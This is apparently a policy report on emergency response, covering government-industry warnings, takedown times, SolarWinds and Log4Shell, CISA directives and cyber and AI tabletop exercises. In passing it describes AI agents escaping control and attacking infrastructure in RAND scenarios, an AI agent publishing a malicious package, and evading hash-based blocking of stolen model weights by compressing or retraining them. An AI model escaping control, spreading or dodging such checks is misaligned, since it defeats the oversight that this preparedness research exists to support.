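In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI used their contacts with the US government to deal with a security risk before there was any attack. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies said they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods.

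The early warning gave the government time to act before anyone published the weaknesses. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called for an immediate speed-up of the move to *post-quantum* cryptography, newer standards based on different mathematics. Eight large technology companies supported the call. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had planned to switch their own systems several years later, moved the date up to the first half of 2027.

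Communication with the public went worse. The NSA described the discoveries as "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", but in a joint statement the same day, it and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Both can be true, since a weakness can be serious before anyone can exploit it, but readers had to work this out for themselves.

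Rumours about AI and encryption were already circulating that week. Two days before the NSA's notice, Anthropic had announced an unrelated, theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards, which independent cryptographers considered impractical. The prices of Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the coordinated statements that the companies and Clayton released on 5 December as an effort to avoid repeating this confusion. Standing contacts need to cover public statements as well as private warnings, and the parties could have agreed on one public text before the first notice.

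The companies have not disclosed when they found the weaknesses or when they told the government, so the time the contact saved is unknown. The case was also an easier test of speed than an escaped agent would be, because the weaknesses had always existed and were not spreading. A response delayed by some hours would have mattered little. The case is better evidence that competitors and a government can share a dangerous secret for a while without its methods leaking.

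### How long fraudulent and illegal sites stay online

Studies of takedowns offer better measurements, since researchers can check every few minutes whether a website still works. *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing* (2007), by Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton, measured the lifetimes of *phishing* sites, which imitate a bank's website to collect customers' passwords. It found that ordinary phishing sites stayed up for about 62 hours on average. The median was about 20 hours, but a minority of sites survived for weeks and raised the average.

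Banks often hire specialist firms to get phishing sites removed. Moore and Clayton examined what happens when these competing firms refuse to share their lists of sites in *The Consequence of Non-Cooperation in the Fight Against Phishing* (2008). One firm may know of a site that imitates another firm's client and do nothing, because sharing the address would help a competitor that had spent less on searching. The client's own firm cannot request the site's removal until it learns that the site exists.

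*The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down*, another paper from 2008, examined phishing sites on free web-hosting services. Sites that the bank's side knew about lasted 4.3 hours on average, while those it had missed lasted about 115 hours, some 27 times as long. The refusal to share doesn't explain the whole gap, because a site that one firm misses may be better hidden, and hosts may be slower to find it too. But the missed sites were on the same kind of service, whose staff could remove a page within hours once the right person asked.

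The same paper found that websites with images of child sexual abuse stayed online for an average of 719 hours, or 30 days, even though the material is illegal almost everywhere and hardly anyone defends it. It attributed the difference to who requested removal. Banks and their contractors wrote directly to hosting companies in any country, while hotlines for abuse images tended to pass foreign cases to the police or a partner organisation there, which added a step and sometimes a long wait. Moore and Clayton concluded that the requester's motivation mattered more than the available legal penalties.

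This is a reason to let a developer call a foreign cloud company directly during an AI incident, with governments informed at the same time. Routing every request through two governments could easily take longer than the technical work.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has before-and-after figures for a standing service. In 2016 it hired the security company Netcraft to find malicious sites and ask their hosts to remove them. Ian Levy's *Active Cyber Defence – One Year On* (2018) reports these changes in how long the median site stayed available:

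| Type of site | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing sites hosted in Britain | 26 hours | 3 hours |
| Sites anywhere that imitated the British government | 42 hours | 10 hours |

For the government brand, the reduction is 88% among British hosts, where Netcraft dealt repeatedly with a limited number of companies and could speak for a national authority. It is still 76% among foreign hosts, where that authority counts for less.

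There was no comparison group, so part of the improvement could have happened anyway as hosts automated their abuse desks. Under the service, Netcraft also looked for sites more actively, sent better evidence and chased slow hosts, so the figures don't isolate the effect of having a known contact. Britain's share of the world's phishing sites fell from just over 5% to about 3% in the same period. Some criminals may have given up, and others may have moved to slower hosts elsewhere.

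A median takedown time of three hours can be misleading, because if a few sites stay up for a month, they may collect most of the passwords. Automation can sometimes make a removal request unnecessary, as when PyPI removed an AI agent's malicious package in less than an hour without anyone contacting it.

### Attack videos, from Christchurch to Buffalo

Removing an original video is a different task from removing its copies. On 15 March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast 17 minutes of the attack live on Facebook. Facebook said the first user report came 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. The company removed the video within minutes of a call from the New Zealand police. By then users had seen it about 4,000 times, and someone had posted a link to a copy on another site.

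In the next 24 hours Facebook removed about 1.5 million uploads of the video. It blocked 1.2 million of them before anyone could watch, but roughly 300,000 got onto the site before Facebook removed them. People had cropped the picture, re-recorded it from a screen or changed the sound, and Facebook identified more than 800 visually distinct versions.

Technology companies already had a joint body for such material, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which adopted a *Content Incident Protocol* after the Christchurch attack. When an attacker's video starts to spread, the forum declares an incident, alerts its member companies and contacts governments. Members add *hashes*, or short digital fingerprints, of the video to a shared database, so companies can check new uploads against them without exchanging the video itself. The protocol sets out in advance what evidence is shared,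 who receives it and what form the request takes.

The forum activated it on 14 May 2022, when a gunman killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, and broadcast the attack on Twitch. Twitch cut off the broadcast within two minutes of the first violence, according to the New York attorney general's report on the shooting. Only about two dozen people had watched it live. The Christchurch broadcast had ended by itself, and nobody reported it to Facebook until 29 minutes after it began.

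The protocol contributed little to Twitch's two-minute response, because Twitch acted on its own service before the forum could have alerted anyone. Twitch was also a different company, with different monitoring, from the one that carried the Christchurch stream. At most, three years of preparation after Christchurch may have made the industry quicker to recognise such a video.

The protocol did poorly at its own task, which was to stop the copies. One viewer was enough to record the broadcast. A copy on the video site Streamable drew more than three million views before the site took it down. The Washington Post reported that a link to that copy stayed on Facebook for more than ten hours and that users shared it about 46,000 times. Hashing a video does not catch links to copies on sites outside the arrangement unless members also share the addresses.

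These figures do not show how many copies the protocol prevented. Facebook's count for Christchurch covers uploads to one service, while the Buffalo figures cover views and shares elsewhere, so comparing them cannot show whether copies spread less in 2022. The first removal was clearly faster, taking about two minutes for Buffalo compared with at least 29 for Christchurch. This reduced the live audience but did not keep the video off the internet.

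Developers could use a similar database for stolen model weights, giving hosting sites a fingerprint of the files to block. An ordinary file hash would catch only exact copies, because changing a single number in the file changes the hash. Compressing the model or training it a little further would evade this check, so hosts would also need a way to recognise a model by its behaviour, which would require running it.

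## US cyber coordination in SolarWinds and Log4Shell

A hosting company that receives the fingerprint of a stolen file can search its own servers for it. US agencies found that kind of search harder in the SolarWinds and Log4Shell emergencies. They received orders within days but took far longer to find the intruders or the affected software.

The first emergency involved SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software many federal agencies used to manage their networks. Russian intelligence hid a back door in Orion that nobody identified until December 2020. The second was Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free component that programmers build into other software to record what that software does. The flaw became public in December 2021. The US government had standing arrangements for such emergencies before SolarWinds and added more before Log4Shell.

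### Who coordinates, who gives orders and who investigates

President Obama's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), usually called PPD-41, divides up the federal response to cyber incidents. The FBI leads the pursuit of the attackers, the Department of Homeland Security (now through CISA) helps victims protect their systems, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence supplies intelligence. If an incident is likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, the economy or public safety, the agencies form a temporary joint team called a *Unified Coordination Group*. The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) adds a Cyber Response Group, chaired from the White House, that meets regularly whether or not there is an emergency.

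A coordination group has no powers of its own, because each agency keeps the authority it already had. Forming one can settle who leads and make it easier to share information, but the group cannot force anyone to disconnect a machine.

CISA can issue an *emergency directive* that tells federal civilian agencies what to do with their computer systems. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise* traces this power to the Cybersecurity Act of 2015. The law requires only a reasonable suspicion of a substantial threat, so CISA doesn't have to prove a break-in first. The power does not extend to military and intelligence systems, state governments or private companies. In an AI incident, CISA could therefore order civilian agencies to disconnect a compromised AI agent, but it could not order the developer or a cloud company to stop it.

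Two newer bodies date from 2021. CISA set up the JCDC, its partnership with industry, partly because of what went wrong in SolarWinds. President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate major incidents afterwards, much as aviation crash investigators do. Its first 15 members came from government and industry, and they relied on companies to give evidence voluntarily. Biden ordered the Board to start with SolarWinds, but it reviewed Log4j instead, between February and July 2022 (Cyber Safety Review Board, 2023). The public record of Log4Shell is therefore much fuller than that of SolarWinds.

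### SolarWinds

The attackers broke into SolarWinds and added a back door to Orion's updates, which customers installed themselves. The back door lay dormant for up to two weeks, so an agency that watched a new update for a few days would have seen nothing odd.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2019 | Earliest reported breach of SolarWinds' own networks |
| Late March 2020 | SolarWinds begins sending out updates that contain the back door |
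| May 2020 | The Justice Department notices odd traffic from a server running Orion |
| 8 December 2020 | FireEye, a security company, announces that hackers have stolen some of its tools |
| 13 December 2020 | FireEye publishes its discovery of the back door; CISA issues its emergency directive that evening |
| 14 December 2020, noon | Agencies must report that they have complied |
| 16 December 2020 | The FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announce a coordination group |
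| April 2021 | The White House blames Russia's foreign intelligence service and stands the group down |

Estimates of how long the attackers had access vary. *Cybersecurity* (2022), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, attributes the January 2019 date to SolarWinds' chief executive. That date would mean 23 months of access before discovery, whereas the Board later put the access at about 14 months. The attackers had about 260 days if the count starts at the first infected updates. CISA issued its order within a day of FireEye's publication, so issuing it within an hour would have shortened that total by less than half a percent.

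FireEye found the back door while investigating a breach of its own systems, which it had noticed because someone registered an unfamiliar phone to an employee's account. The government had missed an earlier chance to find it. Wired reported in 2023 that the Justice Department had brought in Microsoft and the security firm Mandiant after seeing odd traffic in May 2020, and that SolarWinds' engineers had looked for a flaw in their code without finding one. The department says it told CISA at the time. If so, CISA had the information about six months before FireEye's discovery, but nobody recognised what it meant. OpenAI's responders likewise had early information in June 2026 and did not recognise what it meant.

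CISA's *ED 21-01* (2020) ordered civilian agencies to disconnect or power down affected Orion products. Agencies with the necessary skills had to copy the machines' memory first, which preserved some evidence. The order came on a Sunday evening, after Reuters had reported thefts from the Treasury and an agency of the Commerce Department (SC Media's *Disconnect or power down*). Agencies had to report back by noon the next day, according to ClearanceJobs' *Pull the Plug* (2020). Press coverage may have sped up the response as much as the standing power to issue directives did, but without that power officials would have had to persuade each agency separately.

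Unplugging Orion did not remove attackers who had already moved to other systems. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* describes suspected victims where investigators had found no affected SolarWinds software. The intruders there appeared to be forging the digital tokens that prove a user has logged in. Complying with the directive on time would not have contained those intrusions. The House Oversight Committee's *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (2022) reports that the attackers had entered nine federal agencies and that removal was still unfinished more than a year after the discovery.

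The agencies announced the coordination group three days after the first order, so the group cannot have sped up that order. It may have helped afterwards. Agencies told GAO that a central forum improved coordination and that working with companies made their response more efficient. They also said sharing information was often "slow, difficult, and time consuming", and some had kept too few records for investigators. SC Media's *Statutory restrictions hindered federal response to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange* attributes part of these problems to legal limits. PPD-41 assigns roles, but it doesn't remove such limits or require agencies to keep their logs. GAO based its findings on interviews and documents and gave no figure for the time the group saved or lost.

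### Log4Shell

Log4j treated some of the text it recorded as instructions. An attacker could send a web server a specially written line in the field that normally names the visitor's browser. When Log4j recorded the line, it would fetch a program from the attacker's computer and run it. *The Race to the Vulnerable* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki and colleagues, 2022) traces how quickly people began looking for vulnerable servers, and the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) reconstructs the response.

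| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2021 | An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba privately reports the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports Log4j |
| 29–30 November | Apache's volunteers discuss fixes on a public website |
| 1–2 December | Earliest known exploitation, apparently tests |
| 9 December | Details spread on social media, and scanning begins that evening |
| 10 December | Apache releases a fix; CISA publishes a warning and adds the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities |
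| 13 December | CISA opens a public list of affected products |
| 14 and 18 December | Apache releases further fixes, because the first was incomplete and researchers have found related flaws |
| 17 December | CISA issues its emergency directive |
| 23 December, 5 p.m. | Deadline for civilian agencies to protect internet-facing systems |
| 28 December | Deadline for agencies to report on vulnerable applications |

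The flaw had been in Log4j since 2013, but it was much easier to detect than the SolarWinds compromise because an outsider found and reported it. Apache meant to publish a fix before the details came out, but its developers work in public, and the Board suspected that someone had worked out the flaw from a trial version of the fix.

Hiesgen and colleagues watched for scans on blocks of internet addresses that host no services, so nobody has an ordinary reason to connect to them. The first scan arrived at 11 p.m. UTC on 9 December, almost exactly 14 days before the directive's deadline. Malicious scanning of the US addresses peaked on 19 and 20 December, after CISA issued the directive but before agencies had to comply. About 80% of the traffic in that peak came from a single address in Russia, so the peak is weak evidence of how many attackers there were. Scans are also attempts rather than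 successful break-ins, and researchers send them too.

CISA first ordered federal agencies to patch Log4Shell under a routine rule, on the day the fix came out. Adding the flaw to the list on 10 December set a deadline of 24 December, according to Vumetric's *CISA orders federal agencies to patch Log4Shell by December 24th* (2021). The emergency directive a week later moved the deadline forward by one day, to 23 December. Crowell & Moring's *CISA Emergency Directive Requires Immediate Mitigation of Log4j Vulnerabilities* explains that the directive also required agencies to identify every system that accepted data from the internet, then update the vulnerable ones or take them off the network.

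The Board reports that, through the JCDC, CISA received 17 threat analyses from member companies days before the companies published them. Members also gave CISA material that never became public and compared observations in shared chat channels. The figure comes from a CISA official, and CISA's earlier access does not prove that other organizations patched faster. Still, this is one of the few estimates of how much earlier a standing contact delivered information.

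### Finding the software

An order to fix Log4j is hard to carry out without knowing which systems contain it. Programmers had built it into thousands of products, sometimes several layers deep, and Apache had no list of customers to warn. CISA's public list helped staff identify products that contained Log4j, but they still had to find which of their own machines ran those products, and they often had to wait for the manufacturer to release an update.

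One federal department reported spending 33,000 hours on its whole response to Log4j, or about 16 years of full-time work for one person. The Board does not say how much of that time went to searching for vulnerable copies. Other work suffered, including repairs to other flaws. In theory, a *software bill of materials*, a list of the components in a product, would have shown at once whether a product contained Log4j. The Board spoke to groups representing organisations that used such lists, and none reported having found vulnerable copies of Log4j with them. The lists often lacked version numbers and described components inconsistently, so software could not search them reliably.

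The Board reported that organisations that already had good inventories did better. Israel's cyber agency had a database of equipment and its own scanners, and credited its quick repairs to having "the right people in the right place". This is the agency's own assessment, and the Board gives no repair times for comparing it with American agencies.

While they searched, many engineers used stopgaps, such as blocking suspicious requests, deleting the vulnerable file or stopping servers from opening outside connections. Staff could apply some of these quickly across a whole network without first finding every copy. However, some organisations that used them had to redo the work when official advice changed. The repeated updates caused what the Board calls "patching fatigue", and some staff struggled to pick out authoritative advice among the alerts from companies, governments and social media.

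Most large agencies appear to have met the directive's main deadline. A CISA spokesperson said around the end of December 2021 that all large agencies had patched or otherwise protected thousands of internet-connected systems. The agencies reported this themselves, and at least one civilian agency had left a server with the Log4j flaw unpatched. In November 2022, CISA and the FBI disclosed that hackers backed by the Iranian government had entered the agency's network through that server as early as February 2022, about two months after the deadline. CISA noticed signs of the intrusion only in April.

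Outside the government, CISA could only advise. The Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court, warned in January 2022 that it would pursue companies that failed to protect customers' data from the flaw. The Board heard anecdotally that this warning prompted much patching. A regulator that can impose penalties may therefore get a faster response from companies than a technical agency that knows more about the problem.

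The last repairs took years. *Mining for Lags in Updating Critical Security Threats* (2025) found that about 73% of the software packages it studied had moved to a corrected version of Log4j within three months, and 95% within a year. Running systems probably lagged further behind, because their operators still had to install the updated packages. *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope* (2026) cites an estimate of about 125,000 potentially vulnerable servers in December 2023. It also recorded 704,407 connections with attempted exploits to unused Indian IP addresses by the end of October 2025.

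Even so, by July 2022 the Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, and it judged that exploitation had been lower than many experts predicted. The fast response may partly explain this. But many victims did not record or report such break-ins, and attackers may have found the flaw harder to use across many different products than early headlines suggested.

### Why the two cases are not a before-and-after test

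Comparing SolarWinds with Log4Shell is not a fair test of how the government performed before and after the reforms of 2021. It took a few hours to issue an emergency directive in 2020 and a week in 2021, but the second directive followed an order that was already in force. Detection took months in SolarWinds and no time in Log4Shell, but Log4Shell involved no hidden intruder to find.

The two emergencies also required different work. Agencies responding to SolarWinds had to remove a skilled intelligence service from a small number of networks, while those responding to Log4Shell had to update the Log4j component on a vast number of machines, most of which nobody had attacked. A method that works for one may be useless for the other, just as disconnecting Orion did nothing for agencies that did not have it.

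PPD-41 and the power to issue emergency directives existed during both incidents, so comparing the incidents cannot show what would have happened without either measure. Of the newer measures, only the JCDC and the list of known exploited vulnerabilities were in use during Log4Shell, since the review board did not meet until February 2022. Officials had also gained practice between the two incidents. In March 2021, Microsoft disclosed that attackers were exploiting flaws in Exchange, its email server software, and CISA issued a directive the next day. According to GAO, the coordination group for that incident involved private companies more closely than earlier groups had.

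In the Exchange case, CISA issued an order within a day, before the JCDC existed, which makes it more likely that the standing power was responsible for the fast orders. The case also had the same weakness as SolarWinds, because attackers had left tools on some servers that let them back in, and GAO notes that these kept working after the owners installed Microsoft's fixes.

None of the three cases suggests that a power to issue orders speeds up detection. CISA could not order anything until FireEye, Alibaba's engineer and Microsoft had brought the problems to light. In SolarWinds and Exchange, agencies also had to check for intruders after carrying out the order.

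### Deadlines for flaws that attackers already use

Emergency directives deal with one crisis at a time. CISA sets permanent rules through *binding operational directives*. One of these, BOD 22-01, issued on 3 November 2021, created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which proved useful for Log4Shell five weeks later. CISA adds a flaw if it has an official identifier, there is clear evidence that attackers have used it, and there is clear guidance on how to fix it. Civilian agencies then have a fixed time to act, typically two to three weeks, according to *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025).

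This trigger is easy to apply because it depends on whether someone has used the flaw, not on how dangerous the flaw might become. But it takes effect only after someone has become a victim, and secret attacks may not set it off at all. The back door in Orion, for example, would have stayed off the list for as long as nobody knew about it.

Weak evidence suggests that these deadlines sped up patching. CISA reported in 2023 that federal agencies fixed listed flaws an average of nine days faster than other flaws, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems. Bitsight, a security ratings company, found in 2024 that the median listed flaw took 174 days to fix across the organisations it monitored, compared with 621 days for other flaws, but most of those organisations had no duty to follow CISA's deadlines. Attackers are already using the listed flaws and newspapers write about them, so organisations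 would probably have fixed them faster than other flaws even without the list.

Bitsight found that federal agencies, which are bound by the directive, were more likely than other organisations to meet CISA's deadlines. This suggests that the directive had an effect, though agencies also receive help from CISA that most companies do not. Any effect did not come from penalties, since BOD 22-01 required agencies to report their progress but did not penalise agencies that missed the deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

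In June 2026 CISA replaced the rule with a stricter one, BOD 26-04, partly because AI may shorten the time between the release of a fix and the first attack (CISA (2026)). The new deadline depends on whether the system faces the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. Agencies must deal with the most dangerous combinations within three days, including weekends. Others get 14 or 60 days or can wait for the next upgrade (陳 (2026), *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*). Agencies had 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to put the system fully into practice.

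Log4Shell would have been in the three-day group, giving agencies until Monday 13 December 2021, well before scanning peaked. But they would have installed a fix that Apache had to replace the next day, and few could have found every copy of Log4j over a weekend. A shorter deadline might push agencies to use stopgaps first and install the final update later, which would have suited this case.

According to *After Cheap Discovery* (2026), the clock starts when CISA lists the flaw or when the agency records it on one of its own machines, whichever comes first. An agency without an inventory can therefore use up its three days searching for the flaw. The paper accepts that agencies have to set priorities, but objects that the lowest group of flaws now has no fixed deadline. If attackers use AI to exploit flaws that seemed unimportant, that group could become more dangerous before the next upgrade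 arrives.

CISA has since set deadlines measured in days. On Tuesday 27 October 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported such an order for PHP, a programming language used by many websites. CISA issued the order while the extent of successful attacks was still unclear.

### The same bodies in 2026

CISA still has its legal powers, but it has lost some of the people who used them. It began 2025 with about 3,300 staff and lost roughly a third of them that year through buyouts, resignations and dismissals. It still had an acting director in June 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. A smaller agency can still send out an order within a day, but it will find it harder to answer agencies' questions, check their reports, or notice an intrusion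 such as the one in February 2022. The JCDC is more exposed to staff losses than the directives are, because 17 early warnings are of little use unless someone has time to read them.

In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended the memberships of its advisory committees, which left the Cyber Safety Review Board with no members. The Board had completed three reviews in three years and was investigating Chinese break-ins at American phone companies, a review it never finished. Its Log4Shell report came seven months after the incident, too late to help contain it, but the report contains most of the dates and hours needed to judge the response. After the Hugging Face intrusion in 2026, by contrast, OpenAI chose which week the outside investigators examined.

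## What exercises test and what they change

The Cyber Safety Review Board could look for weaknesses in an emergency response only after the damage was done. An exercise lets an organisation look for them earlier, in an invented incident. Governments like exercises, and the largest involve thousands of people. But many exercises cannot measure how long a response would take, and two of the best-known exposed problems that officials still had not fixed when a real pandemic arrived.

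### Which delays an exercise can time

*The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, which examines the response to a mass-casualty terrorist attack, divides exercises into discussions and operations. For timing, it helps to divide operations into command-post exercises and live drills. In a *command-post exercise*, sometimes called a functional exercise, staff work at their usual desks and make real phone calls and decisions, while controllers simulate everything outside the room. In a *live drill*, staff also carry out the decisions.

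| Exercise | Delays it can time | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | None reliably | Anything that takes longer to do than to describe |
| Command-post exercise | Reporting and deciding | Execution, because a controller only pretends to carry out the orders |
| Live drill | Recognising through to verifying, plus detection if staff get no warning | The political pressure and scale of a real crisis |

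Participants in a tabletop can say they would revoke the agent's passwords without finding out whether the tool needs approval from a colleague who is on holiday. But a tabletop is an easy way to learn that nobody knows whether the night shift may call the cloud company. Timing a team is of little use until that is settled, which is a good reason to follow the usual advice and hold a tabletop before anything more elaborate.

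An exercise can measure how quickly defenders detect an attack only if they don't know it is coming. CISA ran such a test in 2023, when its *red team*, staff who play the part of attackers, broke into a federal agency without warning the defenders, who did not notice for about five months.

### The large cyber exercises

| Exercise | Participants | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Storm IX (US, April 2024) | More than 2,200, over three days | Attackers exploit badly configured cloud services, mainly in food and agriculture |
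| Cyber Europe 2026 (EU, June) | More than 5,000, over two days | Attacks disrupt railways and ports |
| Locked Shields 2026 (NATO centre in Estonia) | More than 4,000, from 41 nations | Teams defend a country's simulated systems against live attacks |

CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024) reports on a command-post exercise, which controllers ran from CISA's headquarters while players stayed at their workplaces. Cloud companies provided staff to help customers who called, but got far fewer calls than they expected. Some customers may have had enough expertise of their own. Others had not discovered the cloud part of the attack when the exercise ended, although they had known for three days that they were under attack.

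Many organisations did not know whom to contact, which CISA says led to "confusion and critical lost time". CISA does not say how much time was lost, and its findings came from observations, questionnaires and debriefs, which can show that a delay occurred without measuring it. Some players found that their main means of communication had stopped working and that they had no backup on record. Participants also complained that officials took too long to choose Traffic Light labels for information that was often already public. Many did not understand how the federal government coordinates its response to a major incident, although President Obama's directive had set this out eight years earlier.

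CISA planned a tenth Cyber Storm exercise for autumn 2026, with 2,000 participants. Like its predecessors, it "never touches live systems", according to HSToday's *CISA’s Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises*. This protects the public if a drill goes wrong, but it also means nobody can measure how long an order takes to carry out.

The European series has similar limits. *Cyber Europe 2026* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, describes a scenario in which attackers halted cargo at ports, froze cross-border trains and hit ticketing services with ransomware. The European Commission's *EU-wide cyber exercise tests response to attacks on rail and maritime networks* (2026) calls the exercise the first EU-wide test of the 2025 Cyber Blueprint, which sets out who does what in a crisis. Players also practised requesting help from the EU Cybersecurity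 Reserve, a set of private companies that have agreed to assist in major incidents. The reserve is a form of standing contact, so the time it takes to answer a request would be worth publishing. ENISA intended to evaluate the exercise using the method in its February guide to planning, running and assessing exercises (ENISA, 2026).

The 2024 Cyber Europe exercise aimed in part to check the speed of the channels between national response teams and crisis officials. The most prominent figure in ENISA's *Cyber Europe 2024* (2024) is about confidence rather than speed, with more than 90% of players saying they felt better prepared. A less flattering but more useful finding was that energy companies and national authorities worked well together on reporting incidents but had trouble indicating how an incident might affect other countries.

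Locked Shields, run by the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, comes closest to a live drill because defenders do real technical work on duplicate systems while opponents attack them. It has grown from four nations in its first edition, according to SecurityWeek's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026). The systems include a power grid and air defences, and the organisers added an election system in 2026, according to CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026). Teams' scores are a poor measure of progress over time because the organisers redesigned the scoring in 2025 to reward collaboration and resilience, according to CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025). A team that scored higher in 2025 than in 2024 may not have defended its systems any faster.

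### Exercises about AI incidents

The US government held its first exercise with companies on AI security incidents in June 2024. According to CISA, more than 50 experts spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia, talking through an attack on an AI-enabled system. They came from the FBI, the NSA and companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Nvidia. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes a second tabletop that tested a draft of the JCDC playbook with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that use AI.

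The visible result of the two exercises was the playbook. OpenAI took part in the first tabletop, yet two years later its staff let a run continue after the alert of 27 June. The exercise deserves little blame for this, because discussing how outsiders might compromise an AI system would hardly prepare a company to suspect its own agents.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a two-hour tabletop exercise on loss of control that RAND ran four times, starting in spring 2025, with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts. They played the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

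At first the players did not know who was responsible. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a confrontation over Taiwan, but if an AI agent had escaped, they needed China's help to lock down networks. Some actions made sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications. All four groups doubted that the government could shut down so many systems at once. Players wanted a plan for finding, tracking and switching off compromised machines, and thought the United States had neither such a plan nor the means to carry one out.

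These results are more useful as a list of unanswered questions than as a measurement. The scenario set a one-week gap between its two halves, so the exercise cannot show how long the advisers would have taken to decide. It also set how far the agents had spread, which was one reason players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible.

RAND's later European exercises provide better evidence of what delays decisions. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three sessions in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet ministers facing criminals who used a fictional model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks. Because there was no agreed threshold for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had a political reason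 to hesitate, because their own government had funded the model's developer. In the second half, a rival model appeared that anyone could download, and the government lost the leverage it had over a single company. The scenario involved misuse rather than loss of control, but officials would need a crisis threshold for either.

Other organisations have run similar discussions:

- ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency, used an invented attack involving an airport and its AI supplier.
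- CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* came out of a full-day exercise that the Canadian think tank held with the government's Privy Council Office.
- IST's *Responding to the Unknown*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes giving players ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control.
- Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, had 119 people respond to the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, over ten sessions.

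None of these exercises required anyone to stop a running AI system.

Axios reported in October 2026 that AI companies were also privately working through scenarios for "the day after" a major AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) objects that cyber policy has followed this pattern for thirty years, and that journalists treat the scenarios as evidence of the threat. The warning is fair, because an invented incident can show how people would handle it but not how likely it is. It is a weaker argument against rehearsing, since even a developer that expects no catastrophe needs to be able to stop a test run.

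### Whether exercises improve a response

Research on health emergencies offers the most evidence, and it mostly concerns what participants thought. Skryabina and colleagues reviewed 86 studies in 2017, about three-quarters of them from the United States. The benefits for individuals included feeling better prepared and understanding their roles better. The most common benefits for organisations were finding gaps in plans and a chance to share lessons. Only a few studies reported long-term effects on how people did their jobs or responded to a real emergency.

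Newer reviews have not filled that gap. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* considered the same 86 studies and 353 other search results, and kept 15. One of the 15 drew lessons from 31 American tabletop exercises, using participants' self-assessments, after-action reports and debriefs. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)*, published in 2023, covers 29 papers and describes exercises as undoubtedly an "excellent tool". That certainty is hard to justify because the review also calls for more rigorous evaluation.

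Surveys taken at the end of an exercise are easy to run and usually give favorable results. In *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*, more than 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared after a tabletop exercise. They may have been right, but people who have just spent a day on something tend to think it was worthwhile, and nobody compared how quickly they could respond before and after.

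*Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies* describes a study that timed staff at four Swiss hospital pharmacies. Each pharmacy went through two full-scale exercises at least four months apart, based on a road accident and a terrorist attack with about fifty casualties. Assessors recorded what the staff did.

| Measure | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
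| Time to gather the crisis team | 23 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Expected actions completed | 69% | 84% |
| Average quality of actions, out of 5 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

After the first exercise, three of the pharmacies wrote a disaster plan and the fourth improved the one it had. By the second exercise, they all had a new or improved plan and some practice, and without a comparison group the study cannot show which helped more. Staff may also have got used to being assessed. Even so, a drop from 23 minutes to 5 is too large to dismiss. In an AI incident, saving 18 minutes would matter little if the number of agents doubled every 12 hours, but a great deal if it doubled every 20 minutes.

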